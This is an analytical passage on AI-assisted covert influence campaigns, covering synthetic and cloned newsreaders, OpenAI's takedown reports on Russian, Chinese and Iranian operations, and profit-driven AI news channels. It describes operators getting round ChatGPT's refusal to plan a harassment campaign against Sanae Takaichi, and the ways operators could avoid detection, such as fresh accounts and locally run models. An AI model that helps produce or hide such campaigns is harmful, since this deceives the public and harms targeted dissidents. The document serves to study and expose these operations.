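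In the second quarter of 2025, TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90% of the posts ISD sampled, and X removed 73%, up from 20% in the first quarter. CheckFirst and Reset Tech accused X of doing very little, but most of their evidence dates from before X's improvement, so their finding is compatible with ISD's. ISD could not tell whether platforms were investigating more or the campaign had become predictable enough for automatic filters to catch it.

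### Invented presenters and clones

An invented presenter has to build an audience without the reputation that a clone borrows from a real journalist. If that reputation attracts viewers, clones should draw more of them than invented presenters with the same support.

Cloning real journalists suits operators whose accounts do not last. TikTok removed four or five fake videos for every account it closed in October 2026, according to Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation. Such short-lived accounts have little time to win regular viewers. A familiar Ukrainian journalist's face could persuade people at first sight, whereas an invented newsreader would need weeks of bulletins to do the same. Some operators also change how an invented presenter looks, losing any familiarity the presenter could have gained. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the newsreader of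 Stop News, a Russia-linked operation, changed in appearance between January and June 2025.

A real person can object to being cloned, but nobody could have issued a denial on behalf of the invented presenter who slandered Lai. On Taiwan's election day, Spamouflage posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. When a forged letter with the same endorsement circulated days before the election, his campaign denied it and threatened legal action. YouTube acted on the recordings before many users heard them.

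The person whose likeness is cloned may also be the target. Videos directed at Canadian members of parliament used a clone of a Chinese dissident living in Canada to make inflammatory remarks about the Canadian government. Microsoft describes the videos as part of a campaign that also harassed the politicians on their own accounts. The operators were damaging the dissident's reputation rather than using it to gain credibility, so a few hundred well-chosen viewers would have been enough.

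Sometimes the cloned person is someone few viewers would recognise. In February 2025 Overload's operators took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, discussing a prize she had won. They replaced her voice with a clone that urged Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. The operators were using the look of an academic in a genuine university video, which an invented professor could have provided almost as well. They probably chose real footage just because it was easiest to work with.

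The reported view counts give only a rough idea of which approach draws more viewers. The table includes one operation with human presenters for comparison.

| Operation | Who appears | How it reached viewers | Reported views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf News, 2022 | Stock avatars | Fake accounts | Under 300 for any video |
| House of News, 2023 | Stock avatars | YouTube; VTV also showed material | Nearly 716,000 |
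| For Humanity, 2023 | Invented newsreader | Hacked television streams | None published |
| Spamouflage in Taiwan, 2023–24 | Invented newsreaders | Social media | None published |
| Overload on TikTok, 2025 | Supposed journalists from real outlets | 13 new accounts, probably helped by bots | 3 million |
| Hispan Online, 2026 | Hired human actors | YouTube advertisements | Over 47.5 million |

The difference between Overload's 3 million views and Wolf News's 300 is weak support for the idea of borrowed trust, because bots may account for most of Overload's views. Overload's TikTok accounts also reveal little about the effect of cloned faces, since they mostly used a real broadcaster's name for a person who did not exist, with a profile picture that looked AI-generated. ISD found that one account posing as a Euronews journalist had nearly 300,000 views, while another posing as a Reuters journalist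 had no engagement. Reuters is at least as well known as Euronews, so the difference more likely comes from where the operators directed their bots.

The operators' choices are better evidence than view counts. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the share of Overload's posts on X that impersonated individuals such as journalists and academics fell by 30 percentage points, to 7%, while the share that impersonated media organisations rose from 50% to 70%. The operators had easy access to voice cloning but used it less, perhaps because a logo supplies most of the credibility for much less work, or perhaps because complaints from the people they imitated were getting posts removed.

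By 2025, the makers of pro-Traoré propaganda had moved from unknown avatars such as Alisha to altered videos of Beyoncé, Justin Bieber and Pope Leo XIV praising Traoré, according to AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025). New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* reports that some of the celebrity videos went viral. The famous faces probably helped, but Traoré had also become much better known by then. The writer Yaw Kissi, quoted in ADF Magazine, suggested another explanation, that even an artificial voice can move people if it boldly expresses what they have always felt. On that view, viewers were responding to the message and might have shared it whoever delivered it.

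The Hispan Online case suggests that the type of presenter matters little. In February and March 2026, a network of 30 YouTube channels published at least 90 videos, many of them fake newscasts praising Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela's acting president. The presenters were more than 20 actors living in Argentina, hired through an agency. The videos gained over 47.5 million views because a company called F. G. Medios paid to show them as advertisements, according to Cazadores de Fake News' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy*. Domain records and reporting by the newspaper *La Nación* point to QSocial, an Argentine political communications firm whose director denies involvement. It is not known who commissioned the campaign.

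The same network also ran 30 websites, which published 11,391 articles in a month, or about 13 a day each. They adapted one story for several countries and reused the same photographs, and the Brazilian versions contained mistakes typical of automatic translation. Cazadores de Fake News concluded that the operators had probably automated the writing. The network's videos, which used human presenters and paid promotion, reached millions, but the articles had no comparable promotion and attracted little traffic. Video and text differ in other ways, but advertising is by far the most likely reason for such a large gap.

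At the €0.63 per thousand views that the NATO centre's team paid for its advertisements, the 47.5 million YouTube views would have cost about €30,000. Replacing the actors with avatars would have cost perhaps $1,000, assuming 90 three-minute videos at $3.80 a minute, but the advertising bill would have stayed the same. House of News may also have paid for views on a smaller scale, since Caracas Chronicles refers to its videos as ads. If so, its 716,000 views would reflect ad spending more than Noah's appeal.

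A proper test would have a cloned journalist and an invented one read the same script, and distribute both videos through similar accounts with the same promotion. No operator has done this publicly. On present evidence, using a trusted journalist's likeness may well make a video more convincing to the people who see it, but it does not reliably attract viewers.

### What investigators miss and what they add

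Investigators found these campaigns because Graphika was already watching Spamouflage, Overload's operators wrote to fact-checkers, and For Humanity advertised its own hack. An operator who used new accounts and a newly generated face, and did not seek publicity, would avoid detection in all of these ways. The low reach of known campaigns is therefore weak evidence about the reach of unknown ones. However, a campaign with millions of genuine viewers would be difficult to keep secret, because some of the viewers would be journalists. Undiscovered campaigns are more likely to be in private messaging groups, as in Burkina Faso, or in languages that few investigators read.

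Novelty also affects what gets published. Graphika and Microsoft presented their cases as the first of their kind, and reporters covered them for that reason. A second network with stock avatars would have received much less coverage. Yearly counts of published cases would therefore be a poor measure of how common fake presenters have become.

The way investigators identify a campaign can also distort the sample. ISD used AI-generated voiceovers as one of several signs that an account belonged to Overload. That is sensible for finding accounts, but fakes the operators made by hand were less likely to be counted, so the sample would overstate the share made with AI.

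Reporting on a covert network can bring it more attention. Newspapers on several continents wrote about Wolf News, and their readers must have outnumbered the few hundred people who had seen the videos directly. Those readers learned that the presenters were fake, so the coverage did not simply advertise the videos' claims. But an operator that has to impress its funders, as the Social Design Agency did, may not care whether coverage promotes its videos or exposes them.

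CheckFirst asks journalists to avoid reporting isolated fakes and to explain the wider campaign when they do report one. ISD goes further, recommending that they cover Overload only if it gains notable genuine engagement, changes tactics, or leaves enough data to help platforms and users recognise its content. Such restraint would deny the operators some publicity but make the public record harder to interpret. The failures that now dominate the record would mostly go unreported, so fake presenters would appear to be getting more successful even if nothing had changed.

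## What AI companies and platforms report when they remove campaigns

Graphika and CheckFirst usually start from a published fake and work back towards the people who made it. An AI company can start from the instructions, drafts and sometimes office paperwork that operators leave on its servers. OpenAI has published many reports based on such records. It exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

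Platforms hold different records. Meta can see where a Facebook page's administrators are and can delete the page, but it can't see how they wrote their posts. The companies sometimes help each other. OpenAI began investigating No Bell, the operation that planted articles in African media, after a lead from Meta. Meta removed the operation's Facebook pages.

The table lists the main operations that OpenAI described between October 2025 and October 2026. The last column gives OpenAI's ratings on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads.

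| Operation and date of report | Probable origin | Main uses of ChatGPT | Known audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, October 2025 | Russia | Video scripts, translation, prompts for other firms' tools | About 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos | Two |
| Nine—emdash Line, October 2025 | China | Posts in English and Cantonese | Little or no engagement | Two |
| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere | Articles, translations, comments | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; Argentine news sites | Four (low end) |
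| No Bell, February 2026 | Russia | Long articles, Facebook posts | Largest page had about 3,000 followers; African news sites | Four (low end) |
| Fish Food, February 2026 | Russia | Posts in several languages, sales proposals | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | Three (top end) |
| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | China | Editing status reports | At most four views for any YouTube video against Takaichi | Not rated |
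| Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 | China | Comments, images, code, work reports | No sign of spread beyond its own accounts | Not rated separately |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | China | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Little or no engagement | One |
| Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Promotional posts, logos | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Three (low end) |
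| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Internal reports, some forgeries | Press in Peru and Poland; a member of the European Parliament | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Iran | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | Almost 100 articles, some in outlets with large followings | Four for articles, Two for comments |

### Stop News and its newsreader

Stop News is the only case in the table with a synthetic presenter. OpenAI first exposed the operation in October 2024, but the operators came back. They behaved like a marketing company and also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

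OpenAI could follow most of the production process. The operators pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a video script, then had it translate the script into French and write a description and hashtags that would do well in searches. For their most elaborate videos, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each one, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. OpenAI could not tell which generator they used or which service produced the newsreader.

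One caption contained "ces" where ChatGPT's French translation had correctly used "ses". The two words sound alike, so software probably transcribed the caption from the audio, and nobody with good French read it before publication. In Musser's cost model, this kind of production without a human reviewer is very cheap.

The newsreader drew a small audience. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, an average of 5,100 each, and ranged from 126 to 37,000. Its 56 TikTok videos drew between 87 and 63,300 views each, with an average of 105 likes. Each channel had about 1,900 followers, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

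If each YouTube video lasted a minute and cost the $3.80 estimated earlier for avatar video, all 50 cost $190. For almost the same money, the operators could have made one video and bought it 255,000 views at the €0.63 per thousand that the NATO centre's team paid for advertisements. Making 50 videos was therefore no better for collecting views than making one and promoting it. The length of the videos is a guess, and some of the views may be fake. Still, the comparison suggests that even a nearly free synthetic newsreader has to compete with cheap advertising.

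OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. These findings led OpenAI to lower the rating to Category Two.

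### Fish Food and Rybar's price list

Fish Food supplied text to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, and to accounts with no declared connection to it. The users usually wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. One user also made promotional videos for the Rybar brand with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

The six tweets from a single prompt, described earlier, show distribution more clearly than anything else in these reports. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with 600,000 followers and got about one view for every four of them. The least-viewed came from an account with 827 followers and got one view for every 14 or 15. The difference in followers therefore explains why the first tweet got more views, and it accounts for most of the gap. X's recommendations, fake followers or luck could account for the rest, but two tweets are too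 few to tell which.

The same user produced batches of comments for Telegram. In one batch of four, the second post quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, so text from a single prompt looked like different channels responding to each other. Another batch promoted an article by REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar. Three Telegram channels posted comments from that batch with links to the article. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from its user to all these accounts.

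The user also asked ChatGPT to translate and edit commercial proposals, which give a rare indication of prices. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Rybar's services for unnamed clients included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify them. Another proposal was for an election interference team, apparently for Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi, Cameroon and Madagascar, where one idea was to inflame protests.

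That is less than the Company, the successor to Prigozhin's organisation, spent in a typical month of 2024. But ten million unreviewed posts from a cheap current AI model would cost about $700, little more than 0.1% of the budget. Rybar was selling access to audiences, media outlets and people on the ground, and cheaper writing would hardly affect the price of that access.

The budget is only an asking price, though. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so Rybar may never have found a customer for them.

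### Articles in real news outlets

Trolling Stone, a campaign for the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, has no evident link to a state, but it shows what a hired team can do with the same tools. The operators worked from several countries, and a user in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire actor. The operators set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, filled them with short general news articles and added translated articles about Rudnev.

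Other users in the network then generated comments on the operation's own articles. Instructions sent to Pakistan required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", and the operators attacked the magazine by commenting on the case under its music posts. Some comments referred to a news article that supposedly refuted the magazine. One of the operators had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared.

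None of this drew much response on social media. Typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions, and the pages generally had a few hundred followers. The operation's low Category Four rating is based on the articles that regional news sites appear to have published. OpenAI could not find out how the sites came to accept them.

The No Bell campaign followed a similar pattern. The user wrote prompts mainly in English but sometimes pasted a manager's instructions in Russian, including detailed feedback on drafts. The nickname comes from an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. One of the Facebook pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from a supplier.

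The articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin did better than the pages. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but its library has no record of him, and his photograph matched that of a law student from St Petersburg. A few minutes of checking would have exposed him, which suggests that the editors did not check. On a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, leaving a sentence garbled.

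An Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, took the same approach further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reports that its operators invented seven journalists who wrote about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, including one outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

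A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month. One competent writer could manage that, so the operators did not need AI for volume. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. This is some of the best evidence that AI can help a campaign reach readers as well as improve its output.

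It may also have saved the operators money on distribution. The Company paid journalists and outlets up to $600 an article in Benin, or $60,000 for 100 articles, and far more elsewhere. It is not known whether any of the outlets asked the Iranian operators for money, but if the articles were good enough for editors to accept without payment, the saving on placement was probably much larger than the saving on writing.

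Some of the 100 placements were less impressive than others. For example, one persona posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review.

The Iranian operators also generated social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Across its 30 cases, it found that operations which placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

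That is true almost by definition on the Breakout Scale, where an operation reaches Category Four by appearing in mainstream media. Readership would be a better test, but there are no figures for most of the articles, and an outlet's count of 2 million Facebook followers doesn't measure how many people read a particular article.

### Dark Clark and the schools in Lima

Dark Clark is the only operation that OpenAI has put in Category Five. The operators, apparently based in Russia, worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The evidence suggested a connection to the Company.

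The operators ran a "Social Research Center" through a fake persona called Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, which made much of the centre's output original human research. Hiring people who don't know who they work for is an old and expensive technique, but the operators preferred it to having ChatGPT write the reports.

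By their own account, the operators used a fake email address in May 2026 to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

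The operation received its rating because of this politician's response. The number of people who heard about the event is unknown, and a far-right politician might have made a similar proposal anyway. Bot Mutiny adds that the operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not assume their claims were true. In this case, press reports in two countries support much of the story.

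A forged email to a school does not require AI, and OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also produced some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that the Russian and Iranian operations resembled those "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

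OpenAI's investigators had said much the same more than two years earlier. In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, by then at the company, said that AI let operators produce more and translate better but did not solve the problem of distribution, according to Michigan Public (2024). This consistency gives the claim some support, since the models improved enormously in between. But it comes from one company's team, looking at operators who still chose to use its product.

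### China's "cyber special operations"

The fullest account of staffing comes from one ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the chatbot to edit status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts.

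If those 300 people worked full time at $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's wage range for Russian trolls, they would cost about $3.3 million a year. Chinese police pay may be quite different, but at any plausible wage, one province was spending far more on people than it would need to spend on generating text. The teams also used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to the user, they ran DeepSeek and Qwen locally and experimented with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. So far, AI seems to have supplemented the workforce rather than replaced it.

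An AI model's refusal to help may not stop a campaign, as the one against Sanae Takaichi shows. In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a six-part operation that included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, accusations of far-right leanings, and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that closely followed the plan but left out a proposed section praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

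OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", and found posts using it from late October. In November it found a second version in more idiomatic Japanese, so the operators had presumably noticed the awkward wording of the first. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The tweets typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

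The user's figures for other work are only slightly better. By its own count, one unit had published over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Some of those reactions may have come from the unit's own accounts.

Many of these operations aimed to silence critics rather than reach a large audience. The reports mention over 100 tactics for doing so. Operators claimed that they had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and lookalikes did fill the search results. According to the user, operators also posed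 as US immigration officials to warn a dissident living abroad. Some reports claimed that dissidents had posted less or given up because of the harassment.

This account relies entirely on documents that one person wrote for superiors who wanted to see success. OpenAI found online material matching the hashtags, the fake obituary and a website that published dissidents' personal details, which makes the general picture credible. The figure of 300 operators is harder to verify because nobody outside the province can count them.

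### Data centres, tariffs and a borrowed think tank

The Chinese clusters of June 2026 are more ordinary. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes the first, Data Center Bandwagon, to staff who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and used AI-generated comments and images to complain that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They posted this material next to links to real news stories about the electricity market.

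One of their reports contained a plan to combine everyday Facebook posts from believable personas with paid advertising, and to test different topics and audiences. The operators evidently understood that content alone would not bring them readers, but there is no evidence that this helped them.

The second cluster, Tech and Tariffs, produced political cartoons and short comments in bulk. The operators specified that the cartoons should show Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The posts were in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, which fits the prediction that AI makes it cheap to add languages. They did not attract an audience in any of these languages.

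A related set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, so OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself. OpenAI also needs data centres, which its report calls a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI describes the debate over data centres as legitimate, says that the operators exploited concerns people already had, and found no evidence that they changed public opinion. The report does not claim that opposition to data centres is a Chinese project, but a reader could easily come away with that idea. Because OpenAI's choice of what to publish fits its commercial interest here, independent confirmation would be especially useful.

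The operators of the Burke Institute campaign saved money by copying good articles, which is simpler and costs less than generating mediocre ones with AI, and the result looks more scholarly. Nearly all the articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copies, some with the wrong author attached. An article on migration policy, for instance, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The website also listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, but researchers have since said these affiliations were false, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

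A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles on its behalf. OpenAI could not determine what connected them to the operators in Russia. OpenAI had the clearest view of the parts of the campaign that used ChatGPT, which were mostly the promotional posts.

### What the reports leave out

An AI company sees production in detail, but only on its own service. The user behind No Bell asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. In 2024, OpenAI removed an operation known as A2Z from ChatGPT. It later learned that an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the same actor. Neither company alone could have seen all of that actor's work.

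The most revealing evidence often came from the operators' office work. In the Chinese police case and in Dark Clark, OpenAI learned most from reports that the operators wanted to improve for their superiors. Linvill said the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, as many people do, which helped get them caught. An operator who wrote the same reports in an ordinary word processor and used a local model for propaganda would not appear in the published cases. They therefore probably include too many careless operators and too few who used the cheapest and safest methods.

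OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. It described its October 2025 account of Chinese government-linked users as a selection and a "limited snapshot". The companies report in different forms, so their figures cannot be added together. Microsoft described Spamouflage's synthetic presenters without giving view counts, and the figures for TikTok's removals in October 2026 cover videos and accounts, not viewers.

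AI companies have competing interests in what they report. For OpenAI, finding that operators gained little from ChatGPT makes the product look safe, but finding many foreign operations makes its security work and its arguments about competition with China look more important. A report of a large but ineffective threat serves both interests, and many of OpenAI's reports fit that description.

There is some reason to trust OpenAI's reports. The company lowered one rating after outside researchers corrected it, and it published a Category Five case that made its product look worse. Many of its claims can also be checked, since anyone could look up the Godsin articles or the tweets. *Philstar.com*, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the Nine—emdash Line network. OpenAI's claims about who the operators were are the weakest, because it keeps most of that evidence private.

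### Weak campaigns or early removal

Low reach in a takedown report could mean that the campaign was bad at attracting people, or that a platform removed it before it could. The Takaichi campaign seems at first to support the second explanation, because the user said platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

The accounts that stayed online suggest that the campaign reached few people. The YouTube channel was up for a month, and its most-watched video had four views. If each of the 200 removed accounts had attracted four views a month for a year, the total would have been under 10,000. Platforms may have removed the most active accounts first, but those accounts would need to have drawn at least a hundred times as many views as the remaining ones for the campaign to have mattered much.

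Early removal cannot explain the results of several other operations, which had plenty of time to find an audience. The Stop News newsreader had been on TikTok since at least January 2025 but had only about 1,900 followers that August. The Burke Institute's website dates from February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI announced the ban. A ban by an AI company takes away a writing tool but leaves the operation's accounts, websites and followers in place. Nine—emdash Line continued on X after its operators lost ChatGPT, and most of its posts got little or no response.

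The No Bell campaign is harder to judge. Meta removed three of its Facebook pages when they were new and had almost no followers, so nobody can know whether they would have gained an audience.

Removing accounts probably matters most because it keeps operators on new ones. The Fish Food accounts with large followings could give an AI-written tweet a real audience, but such accounts take years to build or a lot of money to buy. An operator who loses accounts as fast as X removed those in the NATO centre's test will always be posting from accounts like the one with 827 followers. In that case, the campaigns are weak partly because platforms keep removing their accounts, even though no single removal stops a post that was about to spread.

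This would also give operators a reason to plant articles in real outlets, where platform moderators have less influence and an article can stay online for months. The Daily Kos posts by the invented Iranian author were still up when NPR reported on them. The rise of such cases in OpenAI's 2026 reports could reflect such a shift, or only what its investigators happened to find.

Platforms already have the data to distinguish between the two explanations. They could publish how quickly each account was gaining genuine views and followers in the days before its removal. If most were as stagnant as the channel attacking Takaichi, the campaigns were weak. If a substantial number were growing quickly, early removal has kept them from reaching audiences that will never appear in the public record.

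## Artificial news channels with millions of views

Some of the largest audiences for AI-made news video belong to operators with no established link to any government. Many seem to want advertising money, and others remain unidentified. They use much the same software as the covert state networks, so their audience sizes give some idea of how far this material can spread.

### Twenty-six channels and 1.8 billion views

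In March 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, which describes 26 channels in English and Russian with a combined 1,965,892 subscribers and over 1.8 billion lifetime views. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had synthetic presenters behind digital news desks. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits, so presumably nobody had checked them.

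Many of the videos summarised real news about Ukraine, Iran or the Caucasus. Others reported invented events in the same tone. On 2 January 2026, for example, a channel called Expert News falsely claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Other videos reported strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów, for which DFRLab found no credible evidence. A viewer who had checked a few of the true stories would have had some reason to believe the false ones.

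The channels were clearly connected. Eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together, and some videos on one channel carried another channel's branding. DFRLab did not identify the operators.

The 1.8 billion figure overstates the views of AI videos because it counts everything the channels have ever published. The network has been active only since the summer of 2025, but several channels are older, and the oldest dates from 2007. DFRLab suspects that somebody turned these older accounts into content farms in 2025. A count limited to videos posted since that summer would exclude the earlier material, but DFRLab did not publish one. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the 1.8 billion views, which leaves roughly 800 million for the other 25.

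A British study by Reset Tech, the non-profit that also studied Operation Overload, gives a clearer figure because it covers a single year. It found more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels attacking the Labour Party with AI scripts and British narrators. The channels had published over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). That is an average of about 21,000 views per video.

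### Smaller networks in Singapore, Canada and the United States

The Singaporean broadcaster CNA exposed the network of 30 TikTok accounts described earlier, which posted over 550 mostly misleading videos about Singapore and Malaysia. The videos appeared between October 2025 and June 2026, and more than 98% of them used AI-generated or altered material, usually a female presenter, according to Thairath's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). One video claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had begged China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass the city's port.

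The videos had just over 3 million views, or about 5,500 each. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) attributes the 3 million to the roughly 500 misleading videos, which would make the average about 6,000. Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) reported just over 1 million views, or about 3,800 each, for videos that cloned the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba.

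A network aimed at Canadians did slightly better. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) traced 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took footage of real influencers, replaced their voices and redrew their lips. From 7 August to 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos about subjects such as the trade war with the United States, and got 22.1 million plays. One invented story about Donald Trump giving Canada a 48-hour ultimatum got 5.1 million of those plays. Steel found no visible way for the network to make money, and concluded that its operators were almost certainly outside North America. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings, which are weak evidence of where the operators are and no evidence of a government's involvement.

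Extreme political content is poor evidence of a political motive. Ross and his co-authors had earlier found 20 YouTube channels promoting Alberta's secession from Canada, with nearly 40 million views in a year. In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) could not determine who ran the channels but considered political influence a plausible aim, partly because the channels favoured joining the United States about 12 times as often as genuine secessionists did. Within weeks, Canadian journalists traced the channels to three Dutch nationals (Dutch News, *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos*, 2026). BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, reported that at least one of the three admitted involvement and later denied it, and that the journalists concluded the motive was money.

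The New York Times counted at least 304 TikTok accounts on which AI avatars, posing as ordinary supporters rather than newsreaders, praised Donald Trump (republished in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, 2026). Some posts had over 500,000 views, and Trump reposted content from at least one account. The article gives no total, so these examples may not be typical. TikTok reviewed the accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and described the operators as spammers. TikTok has data that outsiders lack, but spam is also less embarrassing for the company than a foreign campaign.

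The table compares the networks for which an average is available with Stop News, the Russia-linked operation whose synthetic newsreader OpenAI described.

| Network | Videos | Views | Average per video | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Labour channels, YouTube | 56,000 | 1.2 billion in 2025 | 21,000 | Apparently commercial |
| Alberta channels, YouTube | 4,474 | Nearly 40 million | 8,900 | Dutch entrepreneurs, by press accounts |
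| Cloned influencers, TikTok and Instagram | 3,201 | 22.1 million | 6,900 | Unknown |
| Singapore and Malaysia, TikTok | 550 | 3 million | 5,500 | Unknown |
| Fake Jack Ma, YouTube | 260 | 1 million | 3,800 | Unknown |
| Stop News, YouTube | 50 | 255,000 | 5,100 | Russia-linked |

The totals differ mostly because some channels published far more videos. The network of cloned influencers got 87 times as many views as Stop News, but it published 64 times as many videos, so its average views per video were only about a third higher. Of the channels in the table, only the anti-Labour ones averaged several times as many views per video as the others.

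The larger networks also have higher averages, which seems to contradict the prediction that extra videos divide a fixed amount of attention. But operators presumably expand when their videos do well, which would produce the same pattern. The larger networks may also have drawn attention from other channels. Steel's network, which grew from two to 108 videos a day in three months, would be a good case for the views-per-video test proposed earlier.

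### What a view count measures

TikTok, Instagram and Facebook generally count a view when a video starts to play, which happens automatically in a scrolling feed. YouTube has counted views of its short vertical videos this way since March 2025. For ordinary videos, it tries to count only people who meant to watch. The threshold is usually estimated at about 30 seconds, but YouTube does not publish the exact rule. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so the 150,000 views of Fish Food's best tweet probably include many people who scrolled past it.

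A thousand views on one platform can therefore represent far more attention than a thousand on another. The Alberta videos lasted about 16 minutes on average. If viewers watched a quarter of each one, the 40 million views would total 2.7 million hours. If people watched the cloned influencers for five seconds each time, 22.1 million plays would total about 31,000 hours. On those assumptions, the Alberta channels had less than twice the views but nearly 90 times the viewing time. Both watching times are guesses, because only the platforms and the channel owners have the real figures.

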